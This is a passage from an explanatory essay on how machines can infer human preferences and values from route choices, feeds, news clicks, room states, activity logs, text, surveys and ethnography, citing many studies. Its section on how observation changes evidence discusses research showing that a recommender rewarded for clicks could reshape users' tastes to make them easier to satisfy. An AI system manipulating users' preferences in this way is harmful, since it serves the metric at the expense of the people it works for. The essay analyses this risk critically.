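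The model had a separate adjustment for every stretch of road. Some of these adjustments may reflect real preferences for particular roads, but others improved accuracy only by correcting errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road, so the model learned a large bonus for it. In the nine test cities, a neural network that used only general features of roads raised driving accuracy from 42.7% to 46.3%, and adding the separate adjustments raised it to 50.3%.

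Preferences are relatively easy to infer from route choices. Travellers type in their destination, so the observer knows the goal and only has to infer how they trade time against hills, tolls or rough surfaces. The map shows nearly all the options, and trips to many destinations provide the variety of environments that Amin and Singh's results require. Few people are repeatedly tempted by a route they later regret taking.

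Even here, the app that records people's choices also influences them. People made these trips while using the app's active navigation, and if Ruth turned left because her phone told her to, the turn is weak evidence that she prefers that road. Testing the model on other trips can't expose this problem, because the app was giving directions on those trips too. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove poor routes, but they accept that their model will still learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

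### Engagement and regret

A feed of posts or videos has few of these advantages. Ruth doesn't type in a destination when she opens a video app, so the platform has to infer what she wants from clicks and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how relying on these signals could mislead even a platform designed only to make her happy.

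They model a user as two systems that share control. The reflective system decides whether to visit and would like to leave after a while. The impulsive system reacts to whatever is on the screen. Their model has four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective system while its interest lasts
- W, the value of what she could have done with the time instead
- q, the probability after each item that the reflective system still wants more
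- p, the probability that an item triggers the impulsive system, which goes on to the next item whether or not the reflective system wants to stop

If she visits, then on average

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that she wants, and the second covers the time after she has had enough. If the net value would be negative, she stays away.

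Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. Here are four feeds that a platform could offer Ruth:

| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As compulsive as she will accept | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds both keep her for 20 items, but one is worth 20 to her and the other is worth nothing. A platform that measures only the length of her visits can't tell them apart. If it makes the third feed any more compulsive, she will stop visiting, and measured engagement will have risen steadily and then fallen to zero.

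Removing all compulsive content wouldn't necessarily help Ruth, because the content that appeals to impulse may also be better. If p rises from 0 to 0.5 and v rises from 2 to 2.2, she watches one more item and the net value of her visit rises from 10 to 11. The platform therefore needs evidence about why she is still watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system's preferences are Ruth's real ones, which some philosophers would dispute. They also assume that she can judge what a visit will be worth, so on average she never loses by visiting. Someone who underestimates her own impulsiveness could do worse than the table shows.

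In *Digital Addiction*, published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured how much self-control matters through a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants could set limits on their own future screen time. Access to these limits reduced use of social media and similar apps by about 16%, which suggests that some people had been using their phones more than they wanted to. Other participants received money to cut down for a few weeks. They continued to use these apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit.

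Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends more on the model than the 16% figure does. It implies that people with perfect self-control would still choose more than two-thirds of their current use, so viewing time contains some information about what they want.

In a preregistered audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the tweets that the engagement-based algorithm showed each user and the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users about both sets. Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users generally preferred the algorithm's selection, but not its political tweets. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and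 hostility, but may have increased content that agreed with users' existing views.

### Stated and revealed preferences for news

Two studies from 2026 compare what people say they want from news with what they click on. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they naturally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to sources that rating organisations considered reliable, but in the mock feed they engaged with reliable and unreliable sources about equally.

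The researchers excluded people who showed no gap between coins and engagement, because they wanted to ask the others how they understood the gap. Their sample therefore can't show how common it is. One participant explained that after liking one post about a conspiracy theory, they received an unwanted flood of similar posts.

In interviews, participants each chose one of three fictional users and arranged a feed for that person from a set of 15 posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, and participants put more reliable sources near the top. Kim and colleagues used fictional users to reduce the pressure on participants to make themselves look good. But arranging a feed for somebody else may reveal more about what participants think people ought to read than about what they would like to read themselves. Unlike a real feed, the engagement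 ranking also wasn't personalised.

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed six months of records from a news app that asked users which categories interested them. Of the 698 users with both a profile and usable clicks, 77% clicked most on a category they had listed as an interest. When Park shuffled the lists so that each user had somebody else's, the figure was still 62%. Much of the agreement would therefore be expected by chance, evidently because many people name and read the same popular categories.

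A second measure gives a less favourable result. Park compared each user's three most-clicked categories with their stated interests. The overlap is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose Ruth says she is interested in politics, health and food, but mostly clicks on food, crime and celebrities. Only one of these five categories is on both lists, so the overlap is 0.2. The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling. For users with at least ten clicks it was 0.31, so some of the apparent disagreement came from too little data.

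The clicks also depended on how the app presented the news. About 65% came through headline sections and 14% through category tabs. People who used the tabs chose articles that were a closer fit to their profiles than people who clicked on headlines did. If Ruth reads a murder story because it is at the top of the screen, her click is partly evidence of the editors' preferences.

Neither stated interests nor clicks can serve as the true answer for scoring the other. People may list interests they wish they had, forget some they do have, or find the categories too broad. Clicks show that someone opened an article, but not whether they read it or were glad they did. A user who says she wants politics but clicks on celebrities might be giving in to temptation, or she might have ticked "politics" because it seemed respectable, and the news app's records fit both explanations.

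### How observation changes the evidence

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts meant to collect better evidence while people watch. The extension detects signs of a mismatch, such as when a user watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, and asks whether she would like to avoid them. It changes her recommendations by simulating viewing behaviour that fits her answers and by inserting and removing videos directly.

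In a ten-day study with 15 people, some used the full system, while the others had to specify and update their preferences on their own initiative. Users of the full system revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the full-system users' feeds and 59% of their viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% in the other group. The study is small, but it illustrates how strongly viewing time can depend on what the feed offers. The second group watched wanted videos in almost the same proportion as the feed offered them, so their viewing time alone would have suggested that they had little preference for those videos.

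Defaults matter for the same reason. If Ruth does nothing when a video ends, autoplay starts another, and a platform that counts minutes would record her inaction as interest. With autoplay off, the same inaction would end her visit and be recorded as a lack of interest. Barua and colleagues' questions could have a similar effect, since someone who hadn't thought about video games might decide she disapproves of them because the software asked.

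These studies show that presentation changes what people click on and watch. More disturbingly, a system could change what people want because this makes them easier to satisfy. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. Suppose Ruth has varied tastes and clicks on half of the videos that an app shows her, or 50 out of 100. If the app instead began with 20 videos of angry arguments, she would click on only 6 of them, but suppose she would also develop a taste for them and click on 64 of the next 80, for a total of 70. An algorithm that maximised clicks over the whole period would show her the angry videos, even if none of its designers had thought of changing her tastes.

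Micah Carroll and colleagues developed the theory behind this concern in a 2024 paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process so that the user's reward function can change and the AI's actions can influence it, and show that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influence the user wouldn't want. Planning over a shorter period can help, because an algorithm that optimized only for the next click would not use 20 videos to cultivate a taste. But a short-sighted system could still change Ruth's preferences by accident.

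It is also unclear what such a system should aim for. If it has to serve the preferences Ruth started with, it will work against her when she comes to love opera. If it can serve the preferences she ends up with, it could count manipulating her as a success. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible definitions of alignment and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

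Their results show what a system would have an incentive to do under certain assumptions, not that any particular feed has done it. To show that a feed has, researchers would need evidence that it changed people's lasting preferences and that the algorithm chose its recommendations because of that effect. Allcott and colleagues' finding that use is habit-forming supports part of the first claim, since it means that what people do on their phones now affects what they do later. But the finding concerns how much people use their phones, and doesn't show that a feed gave them new tastes or that an algorithm learned to do so.

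### Inference from an undisturbed room

A robot can also learn from the results of behaviour it never saw, as in Jeon and colleagues' example of the untrodden carpet. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. Its premise is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot that arrives in a home can infer some of what its occupants want from how the home looks. This is especially useful for learning preferences that nobody thinks to mention, such as that the robot shouldn't break the vase on its way to the door.

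Suppose Ruth has walked past a vase ten times. If she didn't care about it, she would have a 20% chance of knocking it over each time, but if she did, she would be careful and the chance would be 1%. The vase has an 11% chance of surviving ten careless walks and a 90% chance of surviving ten careful ones. A robot that initially assigned a 50% probability to her caring about the vase would raise it to 89% on finding the vase intact. If she had walked past only once, the probability would rise only to 55%, and if she never went near the vase, it would stay at 50%.

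For a given reward function, the algorithm considers every way a noisily rational person could have acted before the robot arrived. It adds up the probabilities of the pasts that lead to the room the robot sees, then adjusts the reward function to make that room more probable. Finally, the robot combines the inferred reward function with its instructions.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds:

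| Scene | What the robot found | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| A vase beside Alice's route | The vase was intact | Walked round it |
| A toy train running on a track | The train and a vase were intact | Avoided both |
| Apple trees and a basket | There were two apples in the basket | Picked more apples, without instructions |
| A train that needs batteries | One battery was gone and the train was running | Put in the remaining battery |
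| A vase far from Alice's route | The vase was intact | Walked into it and broke it |

Simpler methods of avoiding damage did worse in some of these scenes. One robot, programmed to change as little as possible, broke the moving train to keep it in the same place. Robots that avoided changes also left the apples on the trees, and they did not supply the battery unless their instructions mentioned keeping the train running. The inferred reward function let the algorithm distinguish changes Alice would welcome from those she wouldn't.

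Alice had never had a reason to go near the last vase, so its survival was no evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot broke it. This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. When it allowed that she could have started anywhere, it considered routes that passed the vase, concluded that she had probably avoided it, and avoided it too. The robot could learn little from a carpet in the room with the first vase, because the carpet showed no footprints and would have looked the same whether or not Alice had walked on it.

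The robot can also draw a wrong conclusion without doing harm. In the battery scene, it inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around, because that would explain the missing battery nearly as well as her wanting to keep the train running. It still did what she wanted, but the same inference could be a nuisance in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries.

These environments are much simpler than a home. The robot knew exactly how each world worked, and the researchers had chosen the features that a reward function could depend on. The robot also needed to know roughly how long Alice had been acting. In the orchard, she collected two apples in much less time than 100 steps. If the robot assumed she had spent 100 steps there, it concluded that she didn't care much for apples, since she could have picked many more.

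The same error could be serious outside a grid world. Suppose Ruth's oven has been broken for three years. A robot that assumes she could have repaired it at any time will infer that she doesn't mind. But she may not have the money, her landlord may refuse to pay, or she may have been too ill to arrange it. To interpret the broken oven correctly, the robot would need to know what Ruth was able to do about it, which it can't see by looking at her kitchen. Accidents cause a similar problem, because nobody chose to have a shelf fall down this morning. And if several people share the kitchen, its state may reflect the preferences of whoever cared least about cleaning it.

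The consequences would be particularly bad for poor people. Shah and colleagues explain that the inferred reward function usually favours keeping things as they are, because the method assumes that people brought about the current state by pursuing what they want. A robot that treated poverty as a choice would therefore tend to preserve it. Shah and colleagues also point out that the method can miss things people want but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

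### User models from activity logs

The most recent systems combine many kinds of records into a description of one person. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues presented a system that can turn almost anything that appears on a person's computer, such as screenshots, into statements about her, each with a level of confidence. From messages between friends, it might infer that she is getting ready for a wedding. The researchers report that its inferences were accurate and that its confidence was a good guide to whether they were correct. They also built an assistant that used these statements to offer help that people hadn't thought to request.

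*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a selection of a user's recent activity and suggests interests in ordinary words, such as "painting". The system then searches the user's history for events that support each suggestion and drops suggestions with too little support. The user can see and edit some of the remaining interests. In a randomised test, removing parts of the system that respond to newly added interests reduced the share of those interests that produced matching videos the same day, so the edits affected the feed.

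If Ruth removes reality television from her list, it stays off until she changes her mind, even if she keeps watching it. This rule reflects the engineers' normative assumption that an explicit correction counts for more than a habit. It will sometimes be wrong, for example if she removed reality television because a friend was looking at her screen, but she can see her list and change it back.

Meta had 393 users rate 7,261 displayed interests in total, and they judged about 88.5% accurate. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how many interests the system missed. A separate test compared the language model's suggestions with lists that users had checked and completed. About 81% of its first ten suggestions were correct, but its combined score for correctness and completeness was only 0.40 out of 1, partly because ten suggestions can't cover a long list.

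A description of someone's interests can also be accurate without being a good guide to what she wants. Guo and colleagues distinguish whether a user's history supports an interest from whether she agrees with it. Even her agreement may not show what she wants. For example, Ruth, who watches baking videos every night, might confirm that she is interested in cake and still hope to see fewer of those videos while she is dieting.

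More records would help with many of the errors in this kind of inference. Ruth's bank statements could show that she can't afford to repair the oven, and her messages to a friend could show that she hates living without one. But she may have good reason to keep these records private. The messages also include the friend's words, which the friend never agreed to let a machine read. And if Ruth knows that everything she types is evidence, she may start writing with the machine in mind, which would make the evidence less reliable.

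Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. Barnes and colleagues could not release the trips behind the Google Maps results, and only authorised staff could see the raw logs that Park analysed. Independent researchers therefore have to rely largely on the companies' own measurements. Ruth has to decide whether to let a company read her bank statements in return for a working oven.

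## Text as evidence of individual and shared values

Ruth's purchases and viewing history show what she did, but her messages can also show why. If she tells a friend that she ate cake again and wishes she hadn't, a machine has evidence that she regards eating it as a mistake, which a year's record of her eating cake at nine o'clock couldn't provide. People also praise and blame each other in writing, which reveals their standards for situations they have never faced. This is why Russell counts books as evidence of human attitudes as well as actions.

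Text is especially useful when it accompanies a choice, because it can distinguish reward functions that lead to the same choice. The Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked citizens to divide votes among energy policies and write down their reasons, and *Taking a SEAT* (2025) analyses the values in those reasons. Two residents might cast identical votes for wind turbines, one because she wants to stop depending on imported gas and the other because the turbines would earn money for the village. If the payments stopped, only the second would have a reason to change his mind, which could not be inferred from the votes alone.

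### Writing for an audience

Writing is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. A machine can treat a confession of regret as evidence of a mistake only if it assumes that people who express regret usually mean it. How safe that assumption is depends on who the writer expected to read the confession.

Suppose a machine starts with a 50% probability that Ruth wants to give up cake, and she tells her doctor that she does. If 95% of people who want to give it up would say so to a doctor, and 60% of people who don't would say it too, the probability should rise to only 61%. Now suppose she instead writes the same sentence in a private diary, and that 70% of people who want to give up cake would write it there, but only 5% of people who don't. The probability should then rise to 93%. The sentence doesn't contain these percentages, so a machine that found it on a website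 without knowing who it was for would have to guess them.

Researchers extract values from text mainly by labelling the values that sentences express, or by training a language model on a large amount of text and asking it questions.

### Labelling values in sentences

The labelling method needs a list of values. Many researchers use one by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to conflict. A later version divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

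The method then has four steps:

1. Researchers collect texts and split them into sentences.
2. Trained readers mark the values that each sentence expresses.
3. A program learns from these examples to label new sentences.
4. The researchers compare its labels with the readers' labels on sentences it has not seen. If the match is good enough, they can count the values in a much larger collection.

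Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, describe what they believe is the largest collection of this kind, with 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Sixty-six people with research experience in values labelled the sentences, and 21 curators settled disagreements. Under the guidelines, for example, a call to do more to protect the environment expresses the value "universalism: nature".

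In *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (January 2026), Yeste and Rosso tested how well programs could reproduce these labels from English versions of the sentences. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. A perfect program scores 1. Their programs scored about 0.73 on whether a sentence expresses any value at all. Yeste and Rosso conclude that programs can learn this reliably, but about 51% of the sentences express a value, so a program that always answered yes would score 0.67.

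The best system averaged 0.332 at identifying which of the 19 values a sentence expresses. It found values with a distinctive vocabulary much more easily than others. A simpler version scored 0.58 for protecting nature and 0.47 for tradition, but only 0.02 for humility, which is also very rare in the data. Rarity doesn't explain all the low scores, because the freedom to choose one's own actions scored only 0.22 despite appearing more often than either nature or tradition. A profile of Ruth based on these labels might therefore detect her love of woodland but miss her independence.

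Some of these errors reflect disagreement among human readers. Yeste and Rosso found that the program often confused neighbouring values and that many of the answers marked wrong were defensible. They say they cannot fully quantify how subjective the labels are, but other studies give an idea. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and chose its most prominent value from Schwartz's ten. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. For 95% of the texts, at least one of them agreed with a label that two language models had already chosen, but this is a far easier test to pass. In the Dutch energy survey, readers agreed well about the topic of a justification but much less about its values. Using experts may not solve the problem, since Scharfbillig and colleagues report that experts usually agree only modestly more than other people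 do.

In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), Yeste and Rosso gave programs the whole document around each sentence. This slightly raised the average score of the programs trained on the task, by 0.025 to 0.038, but did not consistently help general-purpose language models. Short definitions of the values, with notes on how to tell similar values apart, helped more reliably.

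A correct label can also omit how a sentence treats the value it mentions. The original readers recorded whether a sentence presents a value as attained or under threat, but both of Yeste and Rosso's studies combine the two under one label. "The new law protects our freedom" and "The new law destroys our freedom" would therefore receive the same label, although their writers disagree about the law. A writer can also mention a value in order to reject it. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) addresses this by separately scoring how strongly a Reddit sentence expresses a value and whether it is for or against that value.

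*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds its own list of values from 5,728 dilemmas posted on Reddit, rather than starting with Schwartz's. The researchers asked GPT-4o to name the value behind each option. For someone deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, it named fulfilment and stability. This produced 2,288 values, which the researchers grouped into four broad ones. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's answers and both accepted 92% of them. But they judged whether each answer was appropriate after reading GPT-4o's explanation, and two people can accept the same answer even if each would have chosen a different one. The method also identifies what the writer could see in favour of each option, rather than what she wanted more.

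### How predicting text involves values

A language model's initial training requires no labels. Given part of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous corpus. Researchers can then give the trained model a survey question and read off the probability it assigns to each answer.

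To predict well, the model has to take account of what writers want. Suppose a letter to a local newspaper begins, "The plan to fell the oaks on Mill Lane for a car park is". The next word depends on whether the writer opposes the plan:

P(word | text) = [sum of P(writer type | text) · P(word | writer type, text) over all types of writer]

If 60% of such letters come from opponents, 10% of opponents continue with "disgraceful", and no supporters do, the model should give that word a probability of 6%. If the letter had begun with the writer's memories of climbing those oaks as a child, the share of opponents might be 95%, which would raise the probability to 9.5%. A model that can infer the writer's attitude from the earlier sentence therefore makes better predictions. Training favours any internal calculation that has the same effect as this inference, though the model may not store an explicit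 list of writer types.

The model also has to predict the letter from the shopkeeper who wants the car park. It can do both well without favouring either side, just as a historian can explain a tyrant's decisions without sharing his aims. Modelling a value is therefore different from adopting it, and a machine could model exactly what Ruth cares about and use that to sell her things.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven language models to imagine being a person with one dominant value, such as power, and repeated this for all ten of Schwartz's values. The models then filled in psychological questionnaires. The researchers compared which values went together in the models' answers and in people's, and the similarity averaged about 80 out of 100. Since the same model could play someone devoted to power and someone devoted to kindness, playing either role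 well doesn't show that the model holds that value.

The models may have done well partly because their training data included text about Schwartz's theory, and the researchers used descriptions from that theory in the prompts. The experiment also doesn't test whether the models can estimate what proportion of people hold each value. Yehudai and colleagues got the best match by taking those proportions from studies of people and using a model with no assigned value to represent the 53% of people who have no single dominant value.

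Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that language models absorb human values from text but have no goals of their own. He traces all values to living things' need to keep themselves alive. Language models have no such need and take their goals from users' prompts. This is a good reason not to expect a model to develop an animal's drives from text alone. But later training could still give a model lasting tendencies that nobody asked for in a prompt, and the survey comparisons below suggest that it does.

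### Simulations of individuals

A language model can also use text from one person to predict what that person would say. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as the interviewee would.

The interview-based simulations gave the same answers as the real people to about 69% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. When the people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. The widely reported accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. On the same scale, simulations given only a person's demographic details scored about 71%, so the interviews improved accuracy, but demographic details alone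 accounted for much of the score. The interview-based simulations were much less accurate in games where people decided how to share money.

The simulations were most accurate about groups. The researchers repeated five published experiments on both the people and the simulations. The effect sizes from the two correlated at 0.98, although five experiments are a small sample.

Researchers now often call such simulations *digital twins*. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with twins built from their answers to earlier surveys. On one questionnaire about using information to make decisions, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.46. Across all 19 studies in the project, the average correlation was only about 0.2. The twins also chose recommended responses too often. On one question, the recommended response was to synthesise the available information,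 and 99.8% of the twins chose it, compared with 71.5% of the people. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that language models predict people will choose gambles more rationally than they do.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) extends the comparison to word associations, reasoning biases and personality questionnaires. It too finds that twins match whole populations better than individual people.

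Accuracy about a group's total can differ from accuracy about its members. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 people would give money to a charity. If each person's twin answers at random, with a 70% chance of saying yes, the twins will predict almost exactly the right total. But they will be right for only 58% of individuals, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If every twin says yes, they will be right for 70% of individuals but predict 1,000 donors. Neither set of twins contains any information about which people would give.

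A charity planning its budget might be happy with the first set, but for someone building an assistant for Ruth, a twin with this accuracy is little better than a general prior. Even a perfect twin would only reproduce her answers. If Ruth tells interviewers that she has given up cake, her twin will say the same, whether or not she has.

### Language models and the World Values Survey

If a model learns from what people all over the world have written, we might expect its answers to show the range of human values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in September with 106 models and the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey, which has about 95,000 respondents.

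They asked each model 242 of the survey's questions in 625 imagined situations, which varied in factors such as economic pressure and social norms. They marked each question as counting for or against some of Schwartz's ten values, and used these marks to convert people's and models' answers into ten scores. This put people and models on the same map, where points farther apart represent greater differences in values.

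The models were not spread over the map as people were. On average, leading closed-source models were 87% further from the human average than Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for differences between people, and open-source models were 43% further. Nine of the twelve leading closed-source models were closest to a type of person who scores high on novelty, power and independence, a type that includes only about 10.5% of the survey's respondents. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other models to choose between the options in their Reddit dilemmas, all three favoured exploration and growth over kindness and connection.

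Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values and should not stand in for people in research. The evidence supports this for models that answer in their own voice. But the study compares one model's answers in many situations with those of many different people, and even someone who knew a lot about other cultures would look narrow in that comparison. Yehudai and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can represent a wider range of values when prompted to.

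The results also vary more than the general conclusion implies. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 15% beyond the benchmark, while the much older GPT-3.5 was 105% beyond it and Gemini 2.5 Pro 186%. Only 11 of the 21 representative models gave a narrower range of answers than any national group. Models do not seem to become steadily more alike as they become more capable.

### The corpus and later training

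Two stages of training could produce this narrowness. A *base model* has only learned to predict its corpus. Developers then train it further to be a helpful and harmless assistant, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Zhang and colleagues blame this later training in one part of their paper, and elsewhere argue that a model with limited memory has to compress its corpus and so merges many viewpoints into one.

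Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it can separate the two explanations, because both learned from the same original corpus. Zhang and colleagues compared three such pairs, and in each one the assistant's answers were more tightly clustered and had moved to a different part of the map. Later training therefore causes at least some of the narrowing. The direction of the shift depends on the developer, with early Llama models moving away from the human average and Qwen models moving almost directly towards it. Zhang and colleagues also report that answers became more concentrated between GPT-2 and GPT-5. This is weaker evidence for either explanation, because the corpus, model size and later training all changed.

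An earlier American study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, had found the same effect by comparing models' answers with opinion polls. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. On many questions, one of these models assigned more than 99% probability to a single answer, even where the public was divided.

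An assistant's answers also reflect the preferences of its developers and raters, so researchers who want a record of what people have written should query a base model instead. Those preferences may be better values for an assistant to have, since a faithful record of the corpus would include a good deal of cruelty, but they do not measure what humanity wants.

### Who writes, and about what

Even a model that captured its corpus perfectly would misrepresent people's values, because some people write far more than others. Imagine a town of 1,000 people where 900 support a new cycle path and post one comment each, while the other 100 oppose it and post 20 each. About 69% of the comments will oppose a path that 90% of the town supports. A model trained on the comments would learn the 69% figure, but it could not recover the 90% figure unless it could tell which comments came from the same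 person.

Text datasets also represent languages and countries unequally. About 93% of the words in the training text of GPT-3, released in 2020, were English, although most people in the world do not speak English. According to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, 95% of the arguments in an earlier dataset labelled for values came from the United States. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) notes that all the annotators of the newer Touché23-ValueEval dataset had a Western background.

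In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in many countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. GPT had received further training after learning from its text corpus, so the study can't show how much of this skew came from the corpus.

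Using texts in several languages doesn't automatically solve the problem. In the collection of news and manifestos, 28% of the sentences originally in English express a value, compared with 54% of those translated from other languages. Yeste and Rosso warn that the languages also differ in their news outlets, topics and teams of annotators, any of which could produce the gap, so the figures don't show that English speakers care less about values.

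In every language, people write about what is unusual or important and leave out what everybody takes for granted, which is called *reporting bias*. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted words in a very large corpus and found "murdered" about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. A machine that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that people murder each other about seven times as often as they blink.

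The same bias distorts counts of values. In the training portion of the news and manifestos, annotators applied the two labels for power about 9.6 times per 100 sentences and the two for benevolence, which means caring for people close to you, about 4.2 times. Yet Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared surveys from many countries in 2001 and found that people generally put benevolence first and power last. Newspapers report struggles for power but seldom report everyday care within families. The counts also depend heavily on the type of text. In the dataset of arguments, annotators marked caring for others nearly twice as often as the security of society, while in the news and manifestos they marked the security of society about four times as often as caring.

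A language model can correct for some of this, because text also contains indirect evidence about ordinary life. A novel may never state that its characters want to keep breathing, but their panic when they can't breathe shows that they do. Fiction is less reliable evidence of how common a desire is. Many murderers in novels want revenge for a wrong done years before, because that makes a better story than a drunken argument. A model also needs to recognise that the novelist who wrote a murderer's speech doesn't necessarily agree with it.

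Propaganda is harder to correct for because its writers want it to pass for sincere opinion. A government that pays people to post thousands of messages supporting a war adds thousands of apparent supporters to the corpus. Censorship keeps sincere opinions out of the corpus, and a machine has no way to count what people were afraid to write.

Language models now write a growing share of the text. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people had used language models to help write about 18% of the text in a sample of American consumer complaints by late 2024. Complaints are unusually direct evidence of what people want, but a model can add reasons the customer never had. Training on such text may also reduce the variety of views in later models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's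 output, rare kinds of text disappear first. Their experiments largely replaced human writing with machine writing, and later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data limits the damage.

If Ruth asks an assistant to write to her landlord about a broken oven, the letter will be good evidence that she wants the oven repaired. It might also say that she values their good relationship, even though she can't stand him.

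## History and ethnography as evidence of what humanity values

A machine that works for only one person can learn a good deal from that person's choices and messages, but one whose actions affect everybody would also need to know what humanity values. The record of how people have lived in different times and places is an obvious source of evidence. But "what humanity values" could mean several things, and each calls for different data.

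"What humanity values" could mean the values that all societies share. Researchers look for these by comparing societies, counting each one once regardless of its population. It could also mean the values that most people have held, counting each person once. A survey can't establish these, because only about 7% of the roughly 117 billion people who have ever lived are alive now, according to Population Reference Bureau estimates. Or it could mean the values that humanity is moving towards, which requires comparable records from many dates and a reason to think the movement will continue.

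The values that all societies share, the values that most people hold and the values that societies are moving towards can all differ. For example, nine islands with 1,000 inhabitants each might forbid lending at interest, while a tenth with a million inhabitants allows it. If all the inhabitants agree with their own island's laws, the islands share no value about lending, yet about 99% of the people accept interest. If the nine small islands all allowed interest a century ago, the trend among the islands is against it.

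### Morals in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for values that all societies share. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If two people want the same field, for example, they can fight over it, or the later arrival can leave it to whoever was there first. Leaving it spares both of them a fight, so the theory predicts that people everywhere will think it good to respect prior possession. It makes the same prediction for helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors and dividing disputed resources.

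They tested this on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies that anthropologists have indexed paragraph by paragraph. The 60 societies came from a random sample spread over six regions, which reduces the chance of counting one custom several times because neighbouring societies copied it from each other. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material in the archive, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year.

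The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers initially agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.58. (Kappa is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) For dividing disputed resources, kappa was only 0.14, because the third reader had counted sharing of any kind. The readers then discussed their differences until they agreed.

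In 961 of the 962 observations, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed the thief feared no one. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

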